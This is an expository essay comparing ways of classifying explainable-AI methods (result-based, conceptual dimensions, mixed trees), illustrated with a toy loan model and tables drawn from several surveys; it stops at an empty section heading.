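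- An influential instance is a training case that strongly affected the model's parameters. The simplest way to find one is to delete a case, retrain the model and see what changes. This is impractical for large datasets, so people often use mathematical techniques that avoid retraining. The toy loan model has no influential instances, because nobody trained it.
- An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes the model go wrong, such as a stop sign with noise that a person wouldn't notice.
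- A counterfactual is a similar case with a different prediction.

McDermid and colleagues concede that adversarial examples and influential instances are more useful for making a model robust during training than for explaining it directly. Counterfactuals are therefore the only example-based method they describe that provides explanations in the ordinary sense.

For Wachter and colleagues, an ideal counterfactual changes the input as little as possible. To find it, they search for an input $x'$ that minimises

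$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x'),$$

where $y'$ is the score they want, $d$ is a distance from the original input, and $\lambda$ is a weight that they increase until the score is close enough to $y'$.

The bank would have refused the applicant at (1, 1) if income and savings had added up to less than 0.5. If the distance is the sum of the changes, then lowering the two features to $x'_1$ and $x'_2$ gives a distance of $(1 - x'_1) + (1 - x'_2) = 2 - (x'_1 + x'_2)$. This depends only on the total, so all pairs with the same total just under 0.5 are equally far away, at a distance slightly above 1.5. The applicant could have had an income of just under 0.5 and no savings, savings of just under 0.5 and no income, or just under 0.25 of each. There are infinitely many equally close counterfactuals, and all of them change both features, since losing one completely still leaves a score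 of 1.

Squaring the changes before adding them breaks the tie and makes the even split closest, at a distance of about 1.125 against 1.25 for the two extremes. Wachter and colleagues prefer to add the unsquared changes, because this tends to give counterfactuals that alter only a few features, but they first divide each change by the feature's typical spread in the data. If incomes varied twice as much as savings, a drop in income would count half as much as an equal drop in savings, and the closest refusal would be an applicant with no income and savings just under 0.5.

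The choice of distance can also produce impossible counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then asked what would have led to an average prediction. With plain squared distance, and race restricted to the two values in the data, one counterfactual had a grade-point average of −1.6. Rescaling the features fixed this. The restricted counterfactuals also changed the race of every black student to white but never changed the race of a white student, although the same network made all the predictions. They therefore warn that a counterfactual that doesn't change race is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They recommend offering people several different counterfactuals, partly because a single one may require a change the person can't make.

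### Choosing by what users need

Speith recommends the result-based approach to people choosing a method for an application, because they usually have a good idea of what kind of explanation its users need. This is a strong argument. A bank that wants to tell refused applicants what to change before they reapply can look directly under counterfactuals, without learning how any of the methods work. A classification by functioning would list those methods under several headings.

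Speith adds that people without much background in machine learning can often understand importance scores and examples quickly, while surrogates suit people who know how to probe a model. He offers no user study to support this. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, non-experts using LIME could pick which of two classifiers would generalise better. LIME builds a surrogate, but these people needed only its feature weights, so the experiment doesn't contradict Speith. It also shows that laypeople can use an explanation from a surrogate if someone simplifies it first.

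McDermid and colleagues link users to methods in more detail. They distinguish six purposes of explanation: clarity, compliance, confidence, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement. They also suggest methods for particular people in particular situations.

| Who needs the explanation | Main purposes | Methods for the whole model | Methods for one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator or service provider, before deployment | Confidence, compliance | Interpretable models, adversarial examples, influential instances | None |
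| Accident investigator | Clarity, compliance, improvement | Permutation importance, counterfactuals, Tree SHAP | Kernel SHAP, counterfactuals |
| End user, such as a driver | Challenge, consent and control | None | Kernel SHAP, DeepLIFT, interpretable models |
| Expert user, such as a doctor | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | Permutation importance, interpretable models | Interpretable models, counterfactuals |
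| Person affected by the prediction | Challenge | None | Kernel SHAP, DeepLIFT, interpretable models |

(Tree SHAP is a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees.)

This table makes surprisingly little use of the result classes. Purposes first determine whether an explanation should be local or global and when people need it. The suggested methods then often come from both classes, as they do for the accident investigator. End users and people affected by a prediction may want to challenge it. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly for that purpose, but the table doesn't list them for these groups. McDermid and colleagues describe the table as illustrative, so the omission isn't advice against counterfactuals. They based the six purposes on their own experience with developers, industry and regulators, and call for empirical work to confirm how stakeholders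 and purposes are related.

McDermid and colleagues' medical example is more persuasive. They compared two neural networks that predict whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. But DeepLIFT gave age and gender an importance near zero in the first network and a higher one in the second. The first network also relied more on things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. A regulator would want to know about these differences, and could ask about them without knowing how DeepLIFT works. McDermid and colleagues caution that low importance for gender doesn't make a network unbiased. They also point out that explainability methods only describe what a model does, so its developers still have to justify using age at all.

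### What an importance score means

A regulator comparing two networks needs to know what the scores measure. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) notes that the literature uses "attribution", "relevance", "importance", "contribution" and "sensitivity" as synonyms, although some of these words suggest quite different quantities.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a picture of a car. Sensitivity analysis, which uses the gradient, shows what would make the picture more or less of a car to the network, not what makes it a car. The two can differ even in a linear model. If a score rises by 1 for every unit of income, the gradient is 1 for everybody. But measured from a baseline of 0, income contributes 5 to the score of someone who earns 5 and 0.1 to the score of someone who earns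 0.1. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports this pattern in a regression experiment, where gradients gave features with linear effects a relevance of about 1 throughout. It concludes that plain gradient methods are unsuitable for attributing individual effects. For the loan applicant, an income sensitivity of 0 and an income contribution of 0.5 are both correct.

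The names for this distinction are unfortunate. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls scores for tiny changes "local" and scores relative to a baseline "global", even though both can concern a single prediction. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses the same terms and recommends comparing the two kinds separately because they capture different aspects of the model.

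Importance can also mean how much a feature helps the model predict correctly. Permutation importance (in the table above) shuffles one feature's values across a dataset and measures how much worse the model performs. Suppose income had no connection with savings or with who repays a loan. Income would still affect applicants' scores, but shuffling it wouldn't, on average, make the bank's approvals any less accurate. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) introduces a method that measures this kind of importance for a single prediction, and claims that all other local methods measure how the output responds to changes.

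*Null importance* (2026) addresses the ambiguity by asking what should stay the same when an unimportant feature is removed or changed. Its framework allows functional, statistical, risk-based and causal answers. Two methods that disagree about a feature may therefore be measuring different kinds of importance, in which case the disagreement is informative and both methods may be right.

This is a serious problem for anyone who chooses a method by its result class alone. A result-based scheme could solve it by dividing feature importance methods according to what their scores measure. McDermid and colleagues instead divide them by functioning, into perturbation-based and gradient-based methods. This puts the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients in the same group, although the plain gradient measures sensitivity and Integrated Gradients measures contribution.

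### Methods with more than one result

LIME belongs to two of Speith's classes because its surrogate is linear, so the surrogate's weights also serve as feature importance scores. Ribeiro and colleagues also allow a small decision tree as the surrogate, which would not directly provide a score for each feature.

Whether the user gets importance scores or a surrogate model makes a practical difference. LIME with equal weights and SHAP both give the loan applicant's features 0.5 each, so their importance scores are identical. Their surrogate models differ because SHAP's constant is 0 and LIME's is 0.25. SHAP's model gives the applicant the correct score of 1, but it gives someone with only income or only savings 0.5 when the true score is 1. LIME's model is wrong by 0.25 in all four cases. Someone who receives only the importance scores can't discover either error. This is probably the best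 reason to keep surrogates as a separate class, since a surrogate, unlike a list of scores, can be run on other inputs and checked against the original.

Counterfactuals fit the example class fairly well, because each one is a concrete case to compare with the real one. Unlike a prototype or an influential instance, the case is usually invented. Wachter and colleagues thought their proposal lay outside the existing taxonomies, because it describes how a decision depends on external facts without trying to convey the model's internal logic.

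In his own taxonomy, Speith assigns counterfactuals to feature importance because they show how the input values would have to change to get a different output. The sizes of the changes look a little like scores, but a feature that the counterfactual leaves unchanged may still have mattered, as with the white law students' race. It isn't clear whether a large change makes a feature more important or less. The loan applicant's equally close counterfactuals also rank the features differently. One lowers savings more than income, another does the reverse, and a third lowers both by the same amount.

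## Classifying by separate dimensions: the conceptual approach

The conceptual approach classifies every method along several separate dimensions instead of assigning it to a single class, so it doesn't matter whether a counterfactual is an example or a kind of feature importance.

The core dimensions are stage (ante-hoc or post-hoc), applicability (model-agnostic or model-specific) and scope (local or global). Most of the papers Speith reviewed make these distinctions somewhere, but he counts a paper as conceptual only if the distinctions are central to how it forms its categories.

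### The six-cell grid

The core dimensions give six combinations rather than eight, because applicability varies only among post-hoc methods. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, argue that ante-hoc methods are model-specific by nature, since their purpose is to make a model's workings transparent. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, similarly observe that a model-agnostic method has to be post-hoc.

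| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Ante-hoc | One applicant's path through a decision tree | A small decision tree as a whole |
| Post-hoc, model-agnostic | LIME, Kernel SHAP, counterfactual explanations | Permutation importance |
| Post-hoc, model-specific | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP, Deep SHAP | TCAV |

The seven recurring methods are all post-hoc and occupy only three cells, so the other three contain examples from elsewhere. SHAP appears twice because it has both model-agnostic and model-specific versions. Both are in the local column because each set of SHAP scores applies to one prediction, although Vilone and Longo list SHAP as global. TCAV's position is approximate because its score covers only a class of inputs.

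Of the 21 pairs formed by the seven methods, nine consist of methods that share a cell, counting SHAP in both of its cells, so the core dimensions don't separate them. LIME and counterfactual explanations are one such pair, yet they can give very different impressions of the same decision. Suppose the bank in the toy loan model refuses an applicant with no income and savings of 0.3. With a baseline of 0, LIME gives savings a score of 0.3 and income a score of 0, because switching income "off" changes nothing for someone who has none. A counterfactual would show that an income of 0.2 would have brought the total to 0.5 and secured the loan, but an applicant who saw only LIME's scores might conclude that income was irrelevant.

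### Sokol and Flach's fact sheets

One remedy is to ask more questions about each method. Sokol and Flach propose that every explainability method come with a fact sheet, which they compare to the nutrition label on food. Their template has 36 items in five groups, and they filled it in for LIME as an example.

| Group | Items | Example of an item | Answer for LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 9 | Which models does the method work on? | Any, but in the official software a classifier must output probabilities |
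| Operational | 10 | Can users interact with the explanation? | No, it is a static picture |
| Usability | 11 | Can people act on the explanation? | Only roughly, because it doesn't quantify the effect of changing a factor |
| Safety | 4 | Does the same input always get the same explanation? | Not necessarily, because the method samples at random |
| Validation | 2 | Which user studies have tested the method? | Three studies |

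LIME and counterfactuals differ on several dimensions. One is the explanation family, which comes from a 1993 paper on expert systems and distinguishes associations, contrasts and causal mechanisms. LIME associates features with a prediction, whereas a counterfactual contrasts the actual case with a different one.

Sokol and Flach also include information leakage, warning that counterfactuals can reveal a model's exact thresholds. In the loan model, the approved cases closest to the refused applicant total exactly 0.5, the bank's cut-off. To reduce the leak, Sokol and Flach suggest giving only a general direction, such as "slightly more". This would help protect the bank's model, but the applicant would no longer know how much more income to aim for.

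The fact sheets also allow answers between the extremes of the core dimensions. "Cohort" falls between local and global, and describes an explanation that covers a subgroup of the data or a region of the model's decision space. It suits TCAV better than "global" does. "Model class-specific" falls between model-agnostic and model-specific, and describes methods that work on a whole family of models. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP fit here, since they work on many kinds of neural network. These answers make the grid more accurate, but they don't separate any of the nine pairs that shared a cell, because the two methods in each pair either move together or stay where they were.

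A fact sheet can also record differences between a method and its software. For tabular data, the LIME software first sorts each feature's values into bins. It then samples bins and must draw a random value from each one to query the model. This random step makes the explanations less stable, and a local surrogate doesn't need it. Sokol and Flach believe that such a list of requirements could have prevented some of LIME's known problems. The completed sheet is weak evidence for this, because they wrote it after other researchers had found the problems.

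Not every item is suitable for classifying methods. "Caveats and assumptions" is an open field, and the validation items record what researchers have done to test a method, so the answers can change while the method stays the same. For LIME, many usability answers amount to "no". The method doesn't account for the order of events in time, the user's existing beliefs, or whether the explanation is new to the user. Speith says that Sokol and Flach offer a list of attributes rather than directly attempting a taxonomy. They do call their work a taxonomy, but his description fits most of the 36 items better.

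### Vilone and Longo's output formats

Vilone and Longo searched Google Scholar and the bibliographies of the articles they found, and collected more than 200 articles that propose new methods. They classify the methods by stage, scope, type of problem (classification or regression), type of input data and output format. Sokol and Flach had included an item on "explanatory medium", with similar answers, a year earlier, though Vilone and Longo present output format as a new dimension. Vilone and Longo did give it a larger role, organising their whole review by format.

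They distinguish five formats. An explanation of the approval of the loan applicant at (1, 1) could take any of them:

- Numerical: income 0.5, savings 0.5.
- Visual: two bars of equal length.
- Textual: "Your income and your savings counted equally towards the approval."
- Rules: IF income ≥ 0.5 OR savings ≥ 0.5 THEN approve.
- Mixed: the two bars with the sentence as a caption.

The rule contains information that the other versions lack, because it also applies to other applicants. It is incomplete, since the bank would also approve someone with 0.3 of each. The numbers, the bars and the sentence give much the same information, and a programmer could convert one into another in a few minutes.

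Output format therefore depends partly on the method and partly on how people choose to present its results. Vilone and Longo illustrate their numerical category with bar charts. In the classifications Speith takes from their review, SHAP is numerical while DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LRP are visual, although all four produce one score per feature. Adding output format to the grid would separate SHAP from the other three, but mostly because of convention.

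The dimension is more informative when the format limits what an explanation can contain. Vilone and Longo describe Feature Tweaking, which explains random forests by returning the size of the shift that would move an input into another class. They classify it as numerical because they go by the format of the explanation, even though a random forest consists of decision trees, which might suggest an explanation in rules. A person who wants to inspect the forest's rules can tell from this classification that they need another method.

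Vilone and Longo also suggest which formats suit which people. Developers benefit from rules, which set out a model's logic compactly. Members of the public prefer a more story-like account of which features contributed most, and pictures or text can provide this intuitively. Numbers are compact, but many people find them dull and hard to understand. The contrast between developers and the public relies on a 1989 conference paper, and Vilone and Longo cite nothing for the claim about numbers. These suggestions are reasonable starting points for user studies, but they don't justify choosing a format without testing it on its intended users.

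### Technical dimensions and the people who need explanations

Speith mainly objects that the core dimensions are heavily technical. A psychologist, for example, may want to know how an explanation engages the mental processes that help people understand, and knowing whether the method used the network's gradients does little to answer that.

This is a fair criticism of the core, but the approach can accommodate any question. Sokol and Flach took many of their usability items from social science. One is actionability. A refused applicant can change how many loans they have but not their age. Another is chronology. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who has three loans and would approve them if they repaid any one. Each loan explains the refusal equally well, but people find it more natural to blame the most recent. A method that picked a loan at random would be just as accurate but would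 probably seem odd to the applicant.

Another way to make the scheme less technical is to keep its core dimensions and link them to people. Speith reports that Langer and colleagues did this in a 2021 article in *Artificial Intelligence*. Their model connects dimensions such as scope and applicability to an AI system's stakeholders and their needs. Langer and colleagues expect local methods to interest people affected by a system's outputs more than regulators drafting legislation. Affected people want to know whether a particular decision was discriminatory, while regulators want to reduce discrimination in general. Speith adds that developers may prefer model-specific methods because they want to explore a model's internals.

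McDermid and colleagues' table also links scope to a person's role, listing only global methods for a regulator before deployment and only local ones for a person affected by a prediction. But both links rest on researchers' judgement. A regulator investigating a single complaint would need a local explanation too, so matching scope to the task is probably safer than matching it to the person's role.

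### Adding a dimension

The best argument for the conceptual approach is that people can extend it without rebuilding it. Adding Vilone and Longo's five output formats to a tree with six end points would produce 30 end points, while a table would need only one more column. For this reason, Speith calls the approach "plug-and-play" and recommends it to people who want a solid overview of the field, including those from other disciplines who need a classification for a special purpose.

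*Tertiary Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of 40 systematic reviews, adopted Vilone and Longo's five dimensions, made applicability a separate dimension, and added the type of model from another paper. It then crossed these seven characteristics with twelve categories of method, such as heat maps and decision trees, and checked which combinations the reviews mentioned. It found 14 combinations that appeared to be open for research, including feature graphs for numerical data. A tree with branches only for existing methods would not have shown these gaps.

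However, an empty cell isn't necessarily a research opportunity. The team worked from reviews rather than the original studies, so a method may exist that none of the reviews mentioned. Some combinations may also be empty because nobody has a use for them.

Extending the table also takes work, because someone has to find the answer for every method in it. For a hundred methods, all 36 of Sokol and Flach's items would require 3,600 answers. Their paper came with one completed sheet, for LIME. They acknowledge that a full sheet takes much time and labour, but point out that anyone familiar with a method can fill it in gradually, even years after the method's publication.

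Speith also worries that readers lose the overview when there are this many dimensions. He has reason to, since even if each of the 36 items had only two possible answers, there would be $2^{36}$ combinations, or about 69 billion. Sokol and Flach reply that readers can use as much or as little of a sheet as they want, and can skim the headings. This works for someone who already knows what matters. An engineer who has no access to a model's internals and needs stable explanations can look at two items and ignore the other 34. A newcomer doesn't yet know which items to look at, so a handful of dimensions chosen by someone else is more useful.

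### Are the dimensions independent?

Researchers were still using dimensions in 2026. Sarpong and Commey's five mathematical choices are a set of dimensions for local attribution methods. Innani, You and colleagues apply the three core dimensions to medicine in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, an August 2026 review of over 100 studies in which AI analyses digitised tissue slides. They call the dimensions stage, type and scope, and describe them as orthogonal, meaning that a method's position on one doesn't fix its position on the others. They also say that most methods in their field are post-hoc, model-specific and local.

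These statements are compatible because "independent" can mean either that every combination of answers is possible or that knowing one answer doesn't help predict another. Most people who own a dog may also own a lead, yet a person can own either without the other. Similarly, methods can cluster in one cell even though all the other cells are possible.

But stage and type aren't independent in either sense. Innani and colleagues list 21 methods, which divide as follows.

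| Stage | Model-specific | Model-agnostic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic (ante-hoc) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Post-hoc | 9 | 8 | 1 |

Two of the three intrinsic methods are forms of attention, in which the network itself computes how much weight to give each part of a slide. The third is concept-bottleneck models, which predict concepts a pathologist would recognise before they predict a diagnosis. All three are model-specific, as any intrinsic method must be, while the post-hoc methods are split almost evenly between model-specific and model-agnostic.

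The table also casts doubt on the claim about clustering, since at most ten of the 21 methods, including SHAP, can be post-hoc, model-specific and local. The claim is more plausible if it refers to the methods researchers use most often, because Innani and colleagues report that explainability in the field has mainly been used for visualization, such as heat maps.

Papers define the levels of scope inconsistently. Innani and colleagues include a regional or slide level between local and global, but their definition of "local" already covers an explanation of a single whole slide. They also count an explanation that covers a cohort of patients as global, whereas Sokol and Flach place cohorts between local and global. Two tables could therefore both have a scope column but record different things in it.

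If most methods in use fall into one cell, the core dimensions can't help much in choosing among them. Innani and colleagues add five families of methods, including backpropagation-based and example-based ones, and base their recommendations on the clinical question. For example, they recommend several kinds of heat map for finding out which parts of an image a model relied on. The choice depends on applicability when a hospital has bought closed software and can't inspect the model's weights or gradients. In that case they recommend LIME or RISE, which hides random parts of the image many times and combines the results.

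Merging stage and applicability into one dimension is an easy way to remove the dependence between them, and no information is lost. The merged dimension has three values: ante-hoc, post-hoc model-agnostic, and post-hoc model-specific. Combined with the two values of scope, these give six cells, all of them possible.

In the longer lists, some items depend on others in ways that are harder to remove. Soundness, in Sokol and Flach's template, measures how truthfully an explanation represents the model, so it doesn't apply to ante-hoc methods, where the model and the explanation are the same thing. Two further items, whether an explanation fits what a user already believes and whether it tells them something new, depend on personalisation because the method needs some information about the user. These dependences hardly matter when looking up a single method, since a cell can contain "not applicable".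 They matter more when measuring the similarity of two methods by counting the answers they share. Two ante-hoc methods have the same answer for stage, so they automatically share "not applicable" for soundness, and a simple count would treat this as two similarities when there is only one.

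## The mixed approach: one tree with several kinds of category

Papers that take the mixed approach arrange methods in a tree, which is a natural way to show that one question depends on the answer to another. For example, the choice between model-agnostic and model-specific can appear only on the post-hoc branch, since it doesn't apply to ante-hoc models. At the bottom of the tree, however, these papers list several kinds of category side by side.

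Speith puts four papers in this group. The earliest is the review by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. The others, all from 2021, are by Minh and colleagues, by Angelov and colleagues, and by Belle and Papantonis. Their trees are similar enough for him to draw them as one.

### The tree and its variants

The first division is between ante-hoc and post-hoc. The ante-hoc branch leads straight to kinds of model, such as decision trees. The post-hoc branch divides into model-agnostic and model-specific methods, and the model-agnostic branch ends in four categories:

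- Explanation by simplification means building a surrogate model.
- Explanation by feature relevance is another name for feature importance.
- Visual explanation shows the model's behaviour in a picture, such as a heat map.
- Local explanation covers only part of the model's behaviour, often a single prediction.

The papers differ mainly over the model-specific branch. Barredo Arrieta et al. and Minh et al. include all four categories there too, and Barredo Arrieta et al. add more, such as architecture modification and explanation by example. According to Speith, the other two papers leave visual and local explanations out of this branch.

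His drawing simplifies what Barredo Arrieta and colleagues wrote. They distinguish six kinds of post-hoc explanation, the four above plus text and examples, and regard each as a common way people explain things. But for model-agnostic methods, they name only simplification, feature relevance and visualization, and treat local explanations as part of simplification. They divide model-specific methods first by the kind of model, such as tree ensembles, support vector machines or image networks, and then discuss the relevant kinds of explanation for each.

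Even the first division has exceptions. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, as understandable in itself, and their overview table lists post-hoc analysis of it as "not needed". But in the text they say that it may need post-hoc methods, mainly visualization, when the audience isn't expert. The same model can therefore belong on either side, depending on the audience. Belle and Papantonis admit something similar, which Speith marks with a dotted line from the ante-hoc models to the post-hoc methods.

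### Four categories, four questions

The four categories at the bottom of the tree aren't alternatives to one another, because each one answers a different question.

| Category | Question it answers | Other possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification | How does the method get its information? | By passing scores back through the layers |
| Feature relevance | What does the method deliver? | Examples |
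| Visual | In what form does the result appear? | Numbers, text, rules |
| Local | How much does the explanation cover? | The whole model |

Simplification is the least clear of the four. Speith says it covers the ways of functioning that result in a surrogate, so it could also be an answer to the second question. He considers the term too general to be useful in practice, which is also why he keeps surrogates out of his functioning-based scheme. Someone new to the field might also misread the term as meaning that the original model is simplified.

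A tree that mixes several kinds of category can put one method in several categories and leave another out. Similarly, a library with shelves labelled "novels", "hardbacks", "French" and "short" would have four places for a short French novel in hardback and none for a long English biography in paperback.

LIME belongs in all four categories. For the loan applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 1, LIME with equal weights gave the linear model $0.25 + 0.5\,z_1 + 0.5\,z_2$. This model is a simplification because it replaces the bank's formula with a weighted sum. Its coefficients, both 0.5, are feature relevance scores, and plotting them as two bars gives a visual explanation. The explanation is also local because it concerns only this applicant. Speith agrees that LIME could plausibly go in every category. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues explicitly file it under simplification and local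 explanation, and mention it again when discussing image networks, where it highlights the patches with the highest positive weights.

Other methods fit different combinations of categories. A heat map made from gradients fits feature relevance, visual and local, but it isn't a simplification. Permutation importance fits only feature relevance, unless someone draws a chart of it. A decision tree that imitates the whole model is a simplification, and is also visual if someone draws it. If the four categories can overlap freely, a method that fits at least one of them could have any of $2^4 - 1 = 15$ combinations, but the classification tree has only four places for them.

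The overlap also affects what one can conclude from counting the methods on each branch. Among model-agnostic methods, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found about as many publications on feature relevance as on simplification. But they list LIME and its variants under simplification, although these methods also produce relevance scores. Listing them under feature relevance as well would have made that category larger.

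### Repeating categories or leaving them out

Suppose an author has divided post-hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific, and then wants to show which ones produce pictures. Methods of both kinds can, so "visual" has to appear under both. Reversing the order doesn't help, because "model-agnostic" and "model-specific" would then both have to appear under visual and again under non-visual. The only way to avoid repetition is to leave out a combination, which does no harm if that combination doesn't exist. The top of the tree works well because there are no model-agnostic ante-hoc methods. Further down, nearly every combination exists, so the author must either repeat categories or leave out real methods.

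One drawback of a mixed tree is that a single method can end up in several places. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues discuss LRP once under networks for images and again under networks for sequences, although it works in much the same way in both. They also offer a second taxonomy, for deep learning only, which they adapted from earlier work. It separates methods that explain how a network processes an input, methods that explain what information the network contains, and methods that build a network that is easier to interpret in the first place. The version of LRP for sequences and a gradient-based method for images are in different categories in the main tree but share one in the second taxonomy. Two simplification methods share a category in the main tree but are in different categories in the second taxonomy. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept that many methods can go on different branches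 "depending on the angle the method is looked at".

Repeating the same categories under each kind of model also lets readers compare how people explain different models, and someone who has a support vector machine to explain can go straight to the methods for it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found that most model-agnostic methods extract rules. For support vector machines, the simplification methods were on average much older than the local ones, which were becoming more common. For neural networks, simplification gets harder as the number of layers grows, so feature relevance had become more popular. Speith himself accepts repetition in another kind of tree, made up of questions for choosing a method, where he would let similar questions come up at several points.

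The two papers that leave visual and local explanations out of the model-specific branch have shorter trees, but they exclude combinations that exist. Speith calls this exclusion unfounded, because gradient-based methods often explain a single output and can show the result as a heat map. Grad-CAM, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe, is an example. It uses the gradients that reach the last convolutional layer of an image network to mark the regions that mattered for a given class. It is model-specific because it needs the network's internals, local because it explains one prediction, and visual because its result is a picture.

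Grad-CAM can still go under feature relevance in the shorter trees. But someone who looks under "visual" for a heat map will find only model-agnostic methods. This is particularly unfortunate because Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found visual explanations to be less common among those methods. A model is hard to visualize from its inputs and outputs alone, and almost all the model-agnostic visual methods they found display feature relevance scores.

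The shorter trees could be defended if each category stood for a method's most important characteristic, but this requires a rule for deciding which characteristic matters most. A gradient heat map, for example, would have to count as mainly about feature relevance and only secondarily as a picture of one decision. It is hard to think of a rule that would settle the case of LIME. The categories also seem hard to apply, even in the papers that use them. Speith reports that Angelov and colleagues draw the four categories but discuss methods under somewhat different headings. Belle and Papantonis give no direct examples of local explanations in their discussion. They list counterfactual explanations as local in their overviews but describe them in the section on simplification.

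Leaving out a category can also put methods in the wrong one. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include no category for examples when they discuss model-agnostic methods, so they put influence functions under feature relevance. Influence functions trace a prediction back to the training data, so they identify influential cases rather than features. They also require access to the model's gradients, so it is doubtful that they are model-agnostic.

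### Is the tree good for newcomers?

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues wanted to give newcomers a thorough taxonomy to use as reference material, and Speith thinks the mixed approach suits newcomers best. He argues that it combines the most important distinctions, and that the papers that use it, especially those by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues and by Minh and colleagues, present many methods. But the number of methods is a reason to read any long review, however it classifies them. Vilone and Longo, for example, covered more than 200 articles without a mixed tree.

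The argument about distinctions is better. In five minutes, a reader can learn from the tree that explanations can be post-hoc or model-agnostic, that some are local, and that many imitate the model or score its features. Learning this from Sokol and Flach's 36 items would take much longer. The tree also gives people a place to put each new method they read about, even if the fit is only approximate.

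But Speith also says that readers should treat mixed taxonomies "with caution". Putting the categories on one level suggests that they are mutually exclusive and about equally important, and he calls both suggestions highly misleading. This warning is hard to reconcile with his recommendation, because newcomers are the people least likely to notice the overlap. A newcomer looking for feature scores may not know, as an expert would, that LIME produces them, and so may never look under simplification, where LIME is listed. Speith cites no study of how newcomers use these trees, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

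A warning next to the tree that some methods belong to several categories would prevent much of the confusion. Speith credits Minh and colleagues with openly admitting this overlap. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues deserve some of the same credit, although they make the general point only after going through all the methods.

Ronge, Bauer and Rathgeber, in *Approaching Principles of XAI*, criticise the tree by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues more mildly. They accept simplification, feature relevance, local and visual explanation as valid categories, but object to placing them next to each other, and assign them to different dimensions in their own taxonomy. They also note that the same categories appear at different levels of the tree, for both model-agnostic and model-specific methods, which they consider correct but "not particularly good for clarity".

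This seems about right, and it suggests that repeating categories is less harmful than omitting real combinations. A tree with repeated categories is long and hard to take in, but readers can find what they want by looking in any of the right places. A tree that omits real combinations is easier to read but misleading about which combinations exist. Either tree can serve as an index for finding the names of methods, but the fact that two methods are on different branches is not a good reason to infer that they differ.

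### A tree from 2025

Some researchers still build mixed trees despite Speith's criticisms. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) survey explanations of every stage of a machine learning project, from the data to the quality of the finished model. For methods that explain a model's outputs, they cite Speith on misleading terminology and then build a new tree for readers to navigate according to their research needs. A single survey can't show how common such trees are.

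Their tree is more orderly than the older ones because most levels divide methods by a single criterion. Post-hoc methods are either example-based or feature-based. Feature-based methods are local or global, and the local ones are model-specific or model-agnostic. The model-specific local methods fall into six groups, mostly by how they work (for example, input gradients, backpropagation and input perturbation). LIME appears only once in this tree, as a feature-based, local, model-agnostic method.

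However, the older mixture remains in their summary table, where example-based, local and global methods are three parallel categories. A counterfactual explanation is example-based, but it is also local because it concerns one prediction. Anchors, a method that finds if-then rules for a prediction, is example-based in this table but represents the local methods in another table, which matches methods to users' questions.

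Paterakis and colleagues handle some of the overlap by repetition. SHAP appears in four places:

- The general version is with the model-agnostic methods.
- Deep SHAP is in the backpropagation group.
- Tree SHAP and Linear SHAP are in a group for classic machine learning models.
- Global SHAP values are with the global methods.

This is sensible, because the versions work differently or answer different questions, and someone using a random forest needs to know that Tree SHAP exists. Global surrogates appear twice, once for classic models and once for deep networks. Repeating them is less justified, because a decision tree fitted only to a model's outputs can imitate either kind of model.

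Where they don't repeat, some methods end up in odd places. Global surrogates count as feature-based, presumably because the only alternative is example-based, even though a surrogate need not score any features. Feature visualization, which looks for input patterns that strongly activate parts of a network, is classed as local, although the patterns it finds don't explain any particular prediction. Occlusion and RISE are on the model-specific branch, yet both need only the model's outputs. A hospital with closed software would miss them if it searched only the model-agnostic branch.

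## Do authors put the same method in the same class?

To see whether authors agree, Speith tabulated how five of the papers he reviewed classify the seven recurring methods.

| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller | Vilone and Longo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance (perturbation) | Surrogates | Mixed |
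| SHAP | Feature-oriented | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation) | – | Numerical |
| Integrated Gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (gradient) | Local perturbations | Visual |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation) | Leveraging structure | Visual |
| LRP | Pixel-based | – | – | Leveraging structure | Visual |
| TCAV | Concept model | – | – | Meta-explanation | Numerical |
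| Counterfactuals | – | Local | Example-based | – | – |

A dash means the paper doesn't classify the method. Vilone and Longo's column gives only the output format. Speith included this column to show that format doesn't depend on how a method functions or what it produces.

The other four columns contain 19 classifications, which allow 18 comparisons between two papers that classify the same method. In eight of these, the papers use different words for the same class. In another eight, they name classes that don't exclude each other, mostly because the classes are answers to different questions. In the remaining two, McDermid and colleagues and Samek and Müller seem to contradict each other about how Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT function. These counts depend on how one reads a few categories, but most of the disagreement in the table is clearly not about facts.

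### Different words for one class

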